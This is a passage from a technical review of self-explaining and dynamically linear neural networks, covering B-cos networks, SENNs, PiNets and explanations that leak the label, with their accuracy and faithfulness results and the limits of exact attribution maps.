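| Tiny, with convolutions | 72.6% | 67.3% | 86.8% | 56.5% | 40.4% |
| Base, with convolutions | 76.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

The smallest B-cos transformers lose a lot of accuracy, but the larger ones lose almost none. Putting four convolutional layers in front of the transformer improved accuracy and the attribution maps. Attention rollout, a common method that multiplies the attention shares of successive layers, scored only 25% on a test using grids of four images, because it produces the same map for every class. The test was probably easier than it looks, because the researchers moved each transformer across the grid in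 steps, so it never processed all four images in full at once.

Their convolutional networks, now with normalisation, came within 2 points of the ordinary versions' accuracy after standard training. A B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9%, 0.2 points below the ordinary ResNet-50. Most of the gaps disappeared when the researchers also trained the ordinary networks without biases, so the accuracy loss seems to come more from removing biases than from alignment. A longer training schedule, which other researchers had tuned for ordinary networks, left larger gaps of up to 5 points.

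### Converting trained networks

Training a large model from scratch can cost millions of dollars. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, avoided most of this cost by converting networks that were already trained. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the network six colour channels. After the usual rescaling of the input, the channel for 1 − r is exactly the negative of the channel for r. A weight w on red can therefore become w/2 on r and −w/2 on 1 − r, which gives the same result.
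2. Keep the ReLUs, which are compatible with the linear summary.
3. Treat every linear layer as a B-cos layer with B = 1, without fixing the length of its weights.
4. Set B to 2, set all biases to zero and train the network further.

The first three steps don't change any prediction. The fourth does, and it makes the map readable, as Arya and colleagues showed with a ResNet-18:

| Version | Accuracy | Grid score |
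|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | 68.5% | 87.4% |
| Converted, B = 1 | 70.6% | 33.9% |
| Converted, B = 2, biases kept | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| Converted, B = 2, no biases | 71.5% | 87.6% |

Neither alignment nor removing biases was enough by itself. Changing B and the biases gradually worked about as well as changing them at once, so the researchers changed them at once, which was simpler.

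They measured the speed-up by how soon a converted network matched a B-cos network trained from scratch for 90 passes through the data. A small vision transformer, ViT-S, needed 10 passes, which is 9.0 times faster. For DenseNet-121, the paper gives a speed-up of 4.7 times in one place and 5.0 in another. The average speed-up was 5.2 times. These figures exclude the training of the original network, and the two largest transformers with convolutional layers never matched their counterparts trained from scratch.

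The converted DenseNet-121 reached 76.3%, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network and 73.6% for the B-cos network trained from scratch. Extra training probably explains part of the gain over the ordinary network, since the ResNet-18 also improved with B = 1. A ResNet-50 first trained with a stronger recipe fell from 80.9% to 77.3%.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify pictures into categories it was never specifically trained on. The converted model stayed competitive at this kind of classification, and its maps were much more detailed than Grad-CAM's. As with the 2022 networks, the maps explain only the converted network, so that network also has to make the decisions.

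### Language models and image generators

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and two related language models into text classifiers. They removed all biases and the activation function before the final output, set B to 1.5, and trained each model for its new task while converting it. A word's score is the dot product of its vector and the corresponding weights in W(x).

On news topics and hate speech, the B-cos version of BERT was at most about 1 percentage point less accurate than the ordinary version. On film reviews, its accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 94.1% for the ordinary version, though lengthy extra training on unlabelled text before the task raised it to 91.8%.

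The researchers compared the maps with six post-hoc methods, including attention, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP. They measured comprehensiveness by hiding the highest-scoring words and adapted the grid pointing game by joining texts from different classes. A higher score is better in both tests.

| Test | Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | B-cos map |
|---|---|---|---|
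| Comprehensiveness, news | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Comprehensiveness, film reviews | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| Comprehensiveness, hate speech | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |
| Pointing game, news | 84.5 | 79.3 | 87.9 |
| Pointing game, film reviews | 71.3 | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| Pointing game, hate speech | 67.2 | 65.0 | 77.6 |

The comparison between the last two columns is the fairest because both are for the same model, and the B-cos map always did better there. In comparisons across models, it did slightly worse once, on film reviews. Input times gradient, unlike the B-cos map, does not hold W(x) fixed. It scored only 26.9 for comprehensiveness on the news task with B-cos BERT, so the difference between the two methods can be large in practice.

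Five annotators, all students of computer science or computational linguistics, also rated the B-cos maps as easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning than three post-hoc alternatives. These ratings measure the maps' plausibility, not their faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the alignment that makes B-cos maps readable can also make a model more biased. In the hate speech data, 49% of the test messages containing the word "black" were labelled toxic. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of them toxic, the B-cos version with B = 1.5 labelled 57%, and the version with B = 2.5 labelled 74%. At high B, the model based its predictions on fewer words and gave more weight to the markers at the start and end of the text, which carry no meaning. The experiments covered only classifiers, not models that generate text.

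Image generators are harder to summarise exactly. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, adapted Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture in many steps, guided by a written prompt. Their maps score the words of the prompt but leave out the noisy picture and the step number, which also affect the result and act as biases. When the model failed to draw a shark that the prompt asked for, the word "shark" received just 0.18% of the attribution. The adapted model's pictures were worse than those of ordinary Stable Diffusion.

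### Graph networks

A graph network works on items and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node collects the vectors of its neighbours and computes a new vector for itself. *B-cos GNNs* uses a type of network in which the nodes add their neighbours' vectors together, because a sum of linear maps is itself a linear map. Let x hold the features of all the nodes. If two neighbours have the vectors W₁x and W₂x, their sum is (W₁ + W₂)x. The B-cos units that process the sum multiply it by a matrix W₃, which gives

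new vector = W₃(W₁ + W₂)x

This is again a matrix times the original features, so the same argument applies to each later layer through to the output. The paper leaves other ways of combining neighbours, such as averaging and attention, to future work, although the summary already covered attention in image models.

The loss in accuracy depended on the task. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

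| Task | Ordinary network | B-cos network |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs with a planted motif | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Artificial molecules | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Communities in random graphs | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Compounds active against lung cancer | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Compounds active against HIV | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The lead on digits may be smaller than it looks, because the paper elsewhere gives the ordinary network about 0.90.

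For the first three tasks, the researchers knew which nodes determined the right answer. They compared these nodes with an equal number of the highest-scoring nodes in each map, dividing the number of nodes in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Task | GNNExplainer | Integrated Gradients | GSAT | B-cos map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted motif | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Artificial molecules | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
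| Digits | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

GNNExplainer is a post-hoc method that searches for the important part of a graph, and GSAT is a network with built-in explanations. The B-cos maps did best in every test and took about a millisecond each, compared with about 300 for GNNExplainer. As the paper acknowledges, the overlap measures plausibility, because a network can reach the right answer from other nodes. The tests also cover only tasks on which the B-cos network lost no accuracy. It lost accuracy on the two sets of real compounds, for which nobody knew the correct explanation.

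The maps give no scores to links. When links have features, such as the type of a chemical bond, the network adds these features to the neighbours' vectors, where they act as biases. So even if a prediction depends on a double bond, its map would show only atoms.

### Grid patterns in chest X-rays

Böhle and colleagues had noticed faint grids in the maps of their B-cos ResNets and suspected that the layers that shrink the image caused them. Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks*, considered the maps of standard B-cos networks unsuitable for clinical use because of these grid patterns.

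The cause is aliasing, which also produces false patterns in photographs of finely striped shirts. A convolutional layer shrinks an image by computing its output only at every second position. If the signal alternates between 1 and 0 from one position to the next, the layer samples only ones or only zeros, depending on where it starts. Sampling can represent a pattern correctly only with more than two samples per cycle, a limit known as the Nyquist rate. Finer detail turns into false coarse patterns, which spread through the network and into the map.

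The repaired network computes the layer's output at every position, filters out the finest detail, and then drops every second position. In the example, the filter turns the alternating signal into a constant 0.5, so the starting point no longer matters. The researchers tried BlurPool, which blurs the signal slightly, and FLCPooling, which removes all frequencies above the limit. Both are fixed linear operations, so the network still reduces to one matrix for each image.

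The grid reflected how the original network weighted the pixels, so blurring the finished map would have hidden the grid without changing the weighting. The repair produces a different network whose exact map has no grid.

Kleinmann and colleagues started from ResNet-50 networks trained on ordinary photographs and trained them further on 26,684 X-rays labelled for pneumonia. Without the filters, the B-cos version performed almost as well as the ordinary one:

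| Training | Ordinary accuracy | B-cos accuracy | Pneumonia cases found, ordinary | Pneumonia cases found, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With slightly altered copies of the images | 84.2% | 83.9% | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Also with pneumonia cases repeated | 81.0% | 80.0% | 77.9% | 76.3% |

They also used 15,000 X-rays on which radiologists had marked 14 kinds of abnormality. A patient can have several at once, so the researchers made a separate map for each. They scored the maps by the share of positive attribution inside the marked areas. The version with FLCPooling scored highest on both datasets, ahead of the unfiltered B-cos maps and LayerCAM on ordinary networks. The score depends on the network as well as the map, because even a faithful map would score badly if the network relied on a shortcut elsewhere in the X-ray.

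### Tracing a decision to concepts

Rudin's complaint that a heatmap doesn't show how the network uses a region applies to all these maps. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) address this by adding a layer of concepts to a B-cos network.

The concepts are the learned patterns of a sparse autoencoder at one layer. It has 8,192 or 16,384 of them to choose from, and uses at most 8, 16 or 32 at each position. The rest of the network receives only the autoencoder's version of the activity, so every decision has to pass through the concepts. The encoder has no biases, which makes two exact sums possible:

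logit = sum of the contributions of the concepts

activation of a concept = sum of the contributions of the pixels

In one example, the network misclassified a picture of basketball as volleyball. The pixel maps for the two classes did not show why. The concept scores showed that balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs contributed to both classes, while one other concept supported only "volleyball" and another only "basketball". The classes can be compared this way because they all share the same set of concepts.

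Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3 points compared with the original B-cos networks. To test the concept scores, the researchers deleted concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly the logit fell. It fell faster with their scores than with earlier ways of ranking concepts. At one layer, deleting just a few concepts ruined accuracy because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. Such concepts behave much like biases and explain little about why two images received different labels.

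In one study, 38 volunteers found the concepts much easier to interpret than the network's original channels. Adding pixel maps to the example images raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. The researchers plotted this gain for concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and ratings selected for being low tend to rise somewhat by chance.

The sums are exact, but the concepts in them come without names, so people have to work out what each one represents from the images that activate it most. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic labelling method on the volleyball example, it gave sensible names to the balls and jerseys. But its best label for the people in shirts was "rugby", and its best label for the limbs was "flexible".

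## Networks that compute the map before the prediction

In a B-cos network, the map is visible only after someone multiplies the layers' matrices together. Other networks compute the map first and then add up its scores to get the prediction. Anyone can check this sum, but it is harder to find out why the map has those scores.

### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression. They considered it readable because somebody measured its inputs, each weight shows how its input counts, and the contributions simply add up. They kept this form but had a neural network compute new weights for every input:

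f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) xᵢ

Self-explaining neural networks (SENNs) and CoDA networks both compute new weights for every input. A SENN computes them once, just before the final sum, while a CoDA network computes them inside each of its units.

This is dynamic linearity again. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that it guarantees little without further constraints, as does the survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020). For example, the function x² fits the form if the weight is x. At x = 3, the weight is 3 and the output is 9. In a linear model with a weight of 3, raising x by 0.1 would add 0.3 to the output, but here it adds 0.61.

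SENN training therefore penalises the gap between the weights and the actual slope of the output:

penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

In the example, the slope at x = 3 is 6, so the penalty is 3. When the penalty is low, the network behaves like a linear model with the weights shown near each input. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting.

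The benefit is stability, so similar inputs get similar explanations. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to a digit, an ordinary network's prediction barely changed, but its post-hoc maps changed visibly. They also searched for the small changes to an input that most altered its explanation, and SENN's weights varied much less than the scores of LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods.

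However, a low penalty doesn't make a map readable. A ReLU network without biases has a penalty of zero at almost every input, because its weights equal its gradient, but its maps are still noisy. The penalty compares the weights with the gradient at single points, so it doesn't measure how much the weights jump from one linear region to the next.

### The problem of naming concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought that pixels were the wrong units for explaining images, since people describe pictures in terms of strokes, shapes and textures. They replaced the raw inputs with a small number of concepts h(x):

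f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

An expert can choose the concepts, such as the irregularity of a tumour's outline. Otherwise the network learns them with an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. As in *FaCT*, people have to name each learned concept by looking at the images that activate it most. In the experiment on digits, one concept counted strongly towards two predictions. Most of the images that activated it were 7s, and it seemed to the researchers to stand for diagonal strokes.

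Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that such names can be unreliable. They altered a picture of a 9 slightly so that its concept values came close to those of a 2, while the network still classified it as a 9. The weights θ(x) stayed about the same, as the penalty is meant to ensure, but the training had done nothing to stabilise the concepts. Measured by concept values, altered digits across the test set were often closer to a digit of another class than unaltered digits were to others of their own class.

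They also attacked PrototypeDL, a network whose concepts are distances to 15 learned example images. Its weights are the same for every input, so it gets a perfect stability score. Before the attack, the nearest example to one picture of a 2 was also a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest example was a 0, though the network still classified the picture as a 2.

Lobet and Chiaromonte object that SENN combines two black boxes, one for the concepts and one for the weights. An ordinary classifier has only one black box, because its last layer adds up learned features using fixed weights. The objection is fair for learned concepts but doesn't apply when the inputs are already meaningful. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the table's columns directly as concepts. SENN reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression.

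### Explanatory alignment

Lobet and Chiaromonte propose to keep the features simple and leave only the weights to a neural network. Explanatory alignment is their term for the requirement that an explanation directly construct the prediction. It has three conditions:

- **Intrinsic attributions:** the model itself produces the scores, and no separate procedure estimates them afterwards.
- **Immediate precedence:** the scores lead to the prediction through simple operations, with no complex processing in between.
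- **Interpretable features:** the scores apply to features that people fully understand.

Gradients fail the test of immediate precedence because they are by-products of the computation. Maps that a network produces alongside its prediction also fail it, since the prediction would be the same without them. B-cos networks fail it too, though that is open to dispute.

A model is readable if one can write its prediction as

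ŷ = g(π(x), z)

where π(x) holds the attribution scores, z holds interpretable features and g is a simple function. The scores can depend on x in any way, however complicated. A pseudo-linear model is a readable model in which g is a sum:

ŷ = a + Σ πᵢ(x) zᵢ

The features z can be the same as the input x or different. For instance, a model could take a raw sound recording as x and explain its prediction in terms of a spectrogram z.

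The definitions leave "simple" and "fully interpretable" to judgement. Lobet and Chiaromonte remark that even a linear model can become hard to read when it has too many features, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. People view that many coefficients as a picture instead of reading them one by one, so the coefficients have to form a picture that makes sense as well as give the correct sum.

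### How a PiNet works

Their design, the Pointwise-interpretable Network or PiNet, makes a prediction in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the image into internal features, as in an ordinary classifier.
2. A decoder turns these features into a map with one coefficient for each pixel.
3. The network multiplies each coefficient by the value of its pixel. Lobet and Chiaromonte call this the second look, because the image enters the computation again.
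4. The network adds up the products to get the logit.

A network with several classes makes a separate map for each. In the main experiment there was only one logit, for whether a picture contained a triangle:

logit = a + b² Σ πᵢ(x) zᵢ

The coefficients lie between 0 and 1, and a and b are learned numbers. Squaring b ensures that a higher coefficient never lowers the logit of a picture with non-negative pixel values. Here is an example with four pixels, a = −4 and b² = 5:

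| Pixel | Coefficient | Pixel value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 1.62, so the logit is 5 × 1.62 − 4 = 4.1 and the network predicts a triangle.

Lobet and Chiaromonte's map shows the coefficients, not the products. Pixels 1 and 3 would look equally important on it, though pixel 3 is dark and contributed only an eighth as much. The map also can't show evidence against a triangle, because no product is negative and only the constant a counts against one.

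A "soft" version of the second look replaces every pixel value with 1, so coefficients and contributions differ only by the scale b². This suits images in which brightness is unrelated to the class, but it would not suit a table, where each coefficient must apply to the value in its own column.

### Feedback, ensembles and true maps

PiNets learn from ordinary labels, and nothing in that training directly rewards a sensible map. Lobet and Chiaromonte tried three additions.

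With recursive feedback, the network multiplies the image by its own map, processes the result as a new image and makes a second map. Training penalises the difference between the two:

feedback loss = ‖π(x) − π(π(x) ∘ z)‖

where ∘ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If the first map depended on background that it then filtered out, the second map will differ and the loss will be high.

Ensembling averages the outputs of several networks. This usually makes a model harder to read, as when hundreds of decision trees form a random forest. But an average of sums over the same pixels is again a sum over those pixels. Ten PiNets therefore have one joint map:

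joint coefficient of pixel i = (1/10) Σₘ bₘ² πₘᵢ(x)

where m runs over the ten networks. The joint map is exactly as aligned as the separate ones, and errors peculiar to one network tend to average out.

Strong supervision uses ground-truth maps, in which a person has marked the pixels that should count, and penalises the distance between these and the network's maps. The result depends on the quality of the annotations, so biased annotations would teach the network biased maps.

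### Four criteria for an explanation

Lobet and Chiaromonte judge explanations by four criteria, abbreviated MARS. Their example is a picture of a cat next to a litter box.

| Criterion | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | The map highlights relevant evidence | It marks the cat and not the litter box |
| Aligned | The map directly underlies the prediction | The network computes "cat" from the map |
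| Robust | The map doesn't depend on context | It stays the same without the litter box |
| Sufficient | The highlighted part is enough to recover the prediction | The network still answers "cat" from that part alone |

To measure meaningfulness, they multiply the map's average score on pixels that should count by one minus its average score on pixels that shouldn't. This product, the detection score, is 1 for a perfect map. A map that gives every pixel the same score t gets t(1 − t), which is never more than 0.25. They use a single measurement for both robustness and sufficiency, the change in accuracy when the network receives only the image multiplied by the map, so a large drop doesn't show which of the two is lacking.

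They count all four criteria as parts of faithfulness, but the detection score depends on the network as well as the map, as does the score for the chest X-rays.

### The ToyShapes experiment

The researchers tested these ideas on ToyShapes, artificial grey pictures divided into quadrants that may each contain a square, a triangle or a circle. The shapes vary in size and shade, and a quarter of them are only outlines. The task was to say whether a picture contained any triangles, so the correct map was the triangles' pixels.

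They trained 30 networks of each variant on 1,000 pictures, holding out 200 for validation, and tested them on another 1,000. Each ensemble combined ten PiNets. The strongly supervised networks received 25 true maps along with the 800 labels. For comparison, they also made Grad-CAM maps for convolutional networks with the same design as the PiNets' encoder.

Before any adjustment, every PiNet variant with a suitable decoder had considerably higher detection scores than Grad-CAM. The researchers then converted each map to black and white at the threshold that gave the best detection score on the test pictures. After this step, only the PiNets with feedback or ensembling matched Grad-CAM. The comparison after thresholding is more informative because the raw score also penalises a map for being faint, which has little to do with which parts of the picture it highlights.

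Finding a good threshold requires true maps, which are usually unavailable. PiNets achieved detection scores of at least 0.9 over a much wider range of thresholds, so a user who has to guess the threshold is more likely to get a good map. The 25 true maps helped most, giving nearly perfect detection with no loss of accuracy.

When given only the highlighted parts of the pictures, PiNets also kept more of their accuracy than the ordinary networks did. The improvement was largest with feedback and ensembling, although only feedback trains the networks directly for this result. The extra decoder roughly doubled the training time.

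### Accurate predictions from random-looking maps

One variant was deliberately given a poor decoder, a simple layer unsuited to the spatial structure of images. It classified the images accurately, but its maps looked random, their detection scores were close to chance, and no threshold made them useful.

These maps met all three conditions of alignment, since the network computed every prediction from its map with a plain sum over pixels. Lobet and Chiaromonte explain that the encoder had already computed the answer and the decoder only passed it on. The decoder can give high coefficients to any scattered set of pixels when the encoder detects a triangle, and low coefficients everywhere when it doesn't. The sum is correct in both cases, whichever pixels the decoder uses.

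The other PiNets used transposed convolutions, which enlarge the encoder's features step by step and keep neighbouring positions together. Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that a network with this kind of decoder must produce meaningful maps to predict accurately. Their results show that the decoder strongly favours such maps on simple shapes, but not that accuracy requires them, because a convolutional decoder could still highlight a coherent but irrelevant region.

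### Flood maps from surface areas

A more demanding training target should constrain a network's map more. Lobet and Chiaromonte tested this on satellite images of floods. They trained one network, SegNet, on maps in which people had labelled each pixel as water, no water or invalid. They also trained a PiNet with the same encoder and decoder, but its only target was the number of pixels of each kind in an image. It estimated these numbers by summing the probabilities in its map.

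| | SegNet, trained on pixel labels | PiNet, trained on totals |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with true water | 0.332 | 0.256 |
| Share of water detected | 0.904 | 0.802 |
| Overlap with true dry land | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Average error for water, in pixels | 2,582 | 1,110 |

Overlap here is the area that two maps share divided by the total area they cover together. The PiNet's overlap for water was 23% lower, which is still a good result for a network trained without labels showing where the water was. Its smaller error is unsurprising because training minimised that error. The printed formula for the error compares maps pixel by pixel, which would require pixel labels, but the text describes training on totals only.

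The total area of water can't determine where the water is, because a map with the right number of water pixels in the wrong places would still predict the area perfectly. The PiNet probably put them in roughly the right places because its encoder was pretrained on other satellite images and its decoder was designed for drawing maps. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the architecture matters than that precise targets do, especially since the researchers compared the sharpness of these maps with that of ToyShapes maps, which came from a different network and task.

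### Answers encoded in explanations

The poor decoder is one case of a more general problem. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied models made of two networks. A selector receives the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor gives the answer from those features alone. The selection is meant to be the explanation, and the prediction does depend on it.

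When L2X, one such model, was trained to select a single pixel from each handwritten digit, its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's value can't contain that much information about a digit, but its position can. The selector could recognise the digit itself and then pick a pixel from one place for a 3 and from another for a 7. The predictor would then only have to learn which positions correspond to which digits.

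Jethani and colleagues proved that training rewards a model for encoding the class in its choice of features. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the model is penalized for each feature it selects, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input. A digit image has 784 pixels and there are only ten digits, so the model could use a different pixel to signal each digit.

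Their test for such codes, EVAL-X, trains a separate predictor on random selections of features. Because the selections are random, this predictor can't learn any code from them and has to use the features' values. The table shows the accuracy of four models with their own predictors and with the separate one.

| Model | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
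| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The pixel L2X selected predicted the digit hardly better than guessing among the ten. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid this problem, trains its predictor on random selections from the start, so the predictor does not learn to infer the label from which pixels the selector chooses. The researchers also asked two radiologists to rank the four models' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the others' were between 2.29 and 3.57.

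A selection can also omit a feature that determined which other features mattered. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes a heart scan the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose between the images, then leave troponin out of the selection. On artificial data where one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the other models selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

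### Defining and detecting the code

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a small example. The label is the sum of two independent features, each 0 or 1:

| Features | Shown to the predictor | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | Second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

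The predictor never receives more than one feature, and it is always right only because the choice of that feature reveals the value of the hidden one. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that the choice of features adds no information about the hidden values if and only if its probability depends only on the values it includes. Their method guarantees this by revealing features in steps. It starts in the same way for every input, bases each later choice only on what it has already revealed, and never hides a revealed feature again.

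In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define an explanation as having this fault, encoding, if knowing that the method chose these features helps predict the label beyond what the features' values do. They imagine a method that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair colour when it isn't. Neither feature is medically relevant, but the method's choice between them reveals the diagnosis.

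They also show that EVAL-X is not a complete safeguard. In their example, a third feature, c, determines whether the label copies feature a or feature b, which it does correctly 90% of the time. An explanation that shows whichever feature the label copies, and never c, is encoding. Someone who sees only the value of a can predict the label with 70% accuracy, and someone who also knows that the method chose a can do so with 90%. EVAL-X scores this explanation at 70%, still higher than the 50% for an explanation that always shows c, which is not encoding. In practice, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found that ten-word explanations of film reviews, built to encode the answer, reached 83.7% accuracy on EVAL-X, high enough to pass as genuine.

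Puli and colleagues therefore add a penalty for any information that the choice itself carries. They prove that the resulting score, STRIPE-X, ranks every explanation without encoding above every explanation with it. They used it to find encoding in explanations that language models wrote for film reviews.

Maps made of coefficients can have the same fault. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network trained to output the weights of a linear model for each input can encode the answer in those weights. SENN and PiNets can both fairly be described as such networks. The recursive test for PiNets may not catch this encoding, because the same network makes the map and then interprets the filtered image, so it could learn to recognise its own code in the pattern of remaining pixels. Lobet and Chiaromonte used feedback only with the better decoder, so their results don't show whether feedback would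 have repaired the random-looking maps.

### What the sum guarantees

When a network computes its prediction from the map, the map accurately describes the last step. Every term in the final sum except the constant is multiplied by a coefficient from the map, so a feature with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing. No post-hoc method guarantees this for an ordinary deep network. The guarantee doesn't cover how the network computes the coefficients, which may depend on anything in the input.

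Suppose the lender replaces its fixed weights with a pseudo-linear network. The network receives each applicant's age, but the final sum includes only income, years in the job and debt. Two applicants, aged 30 and 60, both have an income of 60, four years in the job and debt at 30%. The network gives income a coefficient of 0.05 for the younger applicant and 0.02 for the older one.

| | Contribution at age 30 | Contribution at age 60 |
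|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Years in job | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Debt | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Logit | 1.3 | −0.5 |

The lender approves the younger applicant and refuses the older one. Age is the only difference between them, but it appears in neither map, even though each map is aligned and adds up exactly. The refused applicant could check every figure in their own map without finding the reason, which becomes apparent only when someone compares the two maps.

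Adding age to the sum would not be enough, because age could have a coefficient of zero and still change the coefficient on income. The logit would then vary with age even though age had no weight. SENN's penalty discourages this, but PiNet training includes no such penalty.

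## Whether an exact breakdown of the output gives the reason for it

The scores in the maps of B-cos networks and PiNets add up exactly to the output, apart from any constants, and come from the model itself instead of a separate procedure. Both properties are advantages over most post-hoc maps. But such a map gives the reason for the output only if no other set of scores can meet both conditions and the scores leave out nothing that determined the output.

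### Exact splits of a product

Exactness is easy to achieve because it only requires the scores to add up to the logit, which is a single equation. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 scores, so 50,175 of them can be chosen freely. Any function can also be written as w(x) times x at any nonzero input, usually in many ways.

The product f = x₁x₂ is a small example. At (2, 3), the output is 6.

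| Weights | Weights at (2, 3) | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ and 0 | 3 and 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 and x₁ | 0 and 2 | 0 | 6 |
| x₂/2 and x₁/2 | 1.5 and 1 | 3 | 3 |

All three splits are exact at every input, and the weights depend only on the input, so each satisfies the definition of dynamic linearity. So does a split into 12 and −6, with the weights 2x₂ and −x₁. The function doesn't determine how to divide the joint effect between the inputs. The even split is a convention, although it looks fairest because the output would be zero if either input were zero.

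Using the split that the model computes, as the second condition allows, may not settle the matter, because networks with the same outputs can compute different splits. Suppose two networks produce the same output for every input, but one uses x₁ to set the weight on x₂ and the other uses x₂ to set the weight on x₁. Reading off the weights gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 6 in the first network, and the reverse in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues required attribution methods to give such networks identical scores, a condition they named implementation invariance.

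An attribution method may give different breakdowns for two networks that compute the same function. This is fine if the breakdown is meant to describe the mechanism, because the two mechanisms differ. It is a problem if the breakdown is meant to give the reason for the output, because the grounds for refusing a loan shouldn't change when the lender replaces its software with an equivalent program.

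### Two exact maps of one B-cos network

Even a single network can have more than one exact map. In the two-layer B-cos example at (3, 4), the built-in map gives the inputs 1.69 and 3.01, while input times gradient gives 1.00 and 3.70. Both pairs add up to the output, 4.70.

The second pair is exact because the network's output scales in proportion to its input. Doubling both inputs leaves every cosine unchanged and doubles the length of the vector that each unit receives. Each unit's output therefore doubles, and so does the network's. If f(cx) = c f(x) for every positive number c, Euler's theorem states that

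x₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + x₂ ∂f/∂x₂ = f(x)

Differentiating both sides of f(cx) = c f(x) with respect to c and setting c to 1 proves the theorem. The theorem would not apply in this form if the network had biases, which don't grow with the input. It doesn't apply to the product x₁x₂ either, because the product quadruples when the inputs double. At (2, 3), input times gradient assigns 6 to each input, for a total of 12, which is twice the output of 6.

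In a network that scales this way, the gradient is also the same at every point on the line from zero to the input. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline therefore gives 1.00 and 3.70 as well. The two standard methods give the same values, which differ from those of the built-in map, though all three methods are complete.

The product rule shows where the difference comes from:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Wᵢ(x) + x₁ ∂W₁/∂xᵢ + x₂ ∂W₂/∂xᵢ

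The B-cos map uses only the first term. The other two describe how xᵢ helped set the weights, and the map omits them because it treats the cosine factors as fixed. In the example, the omitted terms total −0.69 for x₁ and +0.69 for x₂. The gradient assigns x₁ a smaller contribution because x₁ also drives the second unit, whose output turns the second layer's input away from that layer's weights. The omitted terms cancel across inputs, so checking the sum can't reveal that they are missing.

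### An input with a score of zero that determines the output

A single B-cos unit can show how serious this omission is. Let its weights be (1, 0) and B = 2, so its output is x₁²/‖x‖. Suppose also that x₁ is always 1.

| Input | Output | B-cos map | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 and 0 | 1.00 and 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 and 0 | 1.06 and −0.35 |
| (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0.32 and 0 | 0.60 and −0.28 |

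Only x₂ changes between the inputs, so every difference in output comes from it. Yet the B-cos map attributes the whole output to x₁ each time. Because x₁ is the same in the first and third inputs, the map doesn't show why the third scored so much lower.

This unit produces only a tenth of its maximum output for the third input. Training makes such units less likely but doesn't rule them out.

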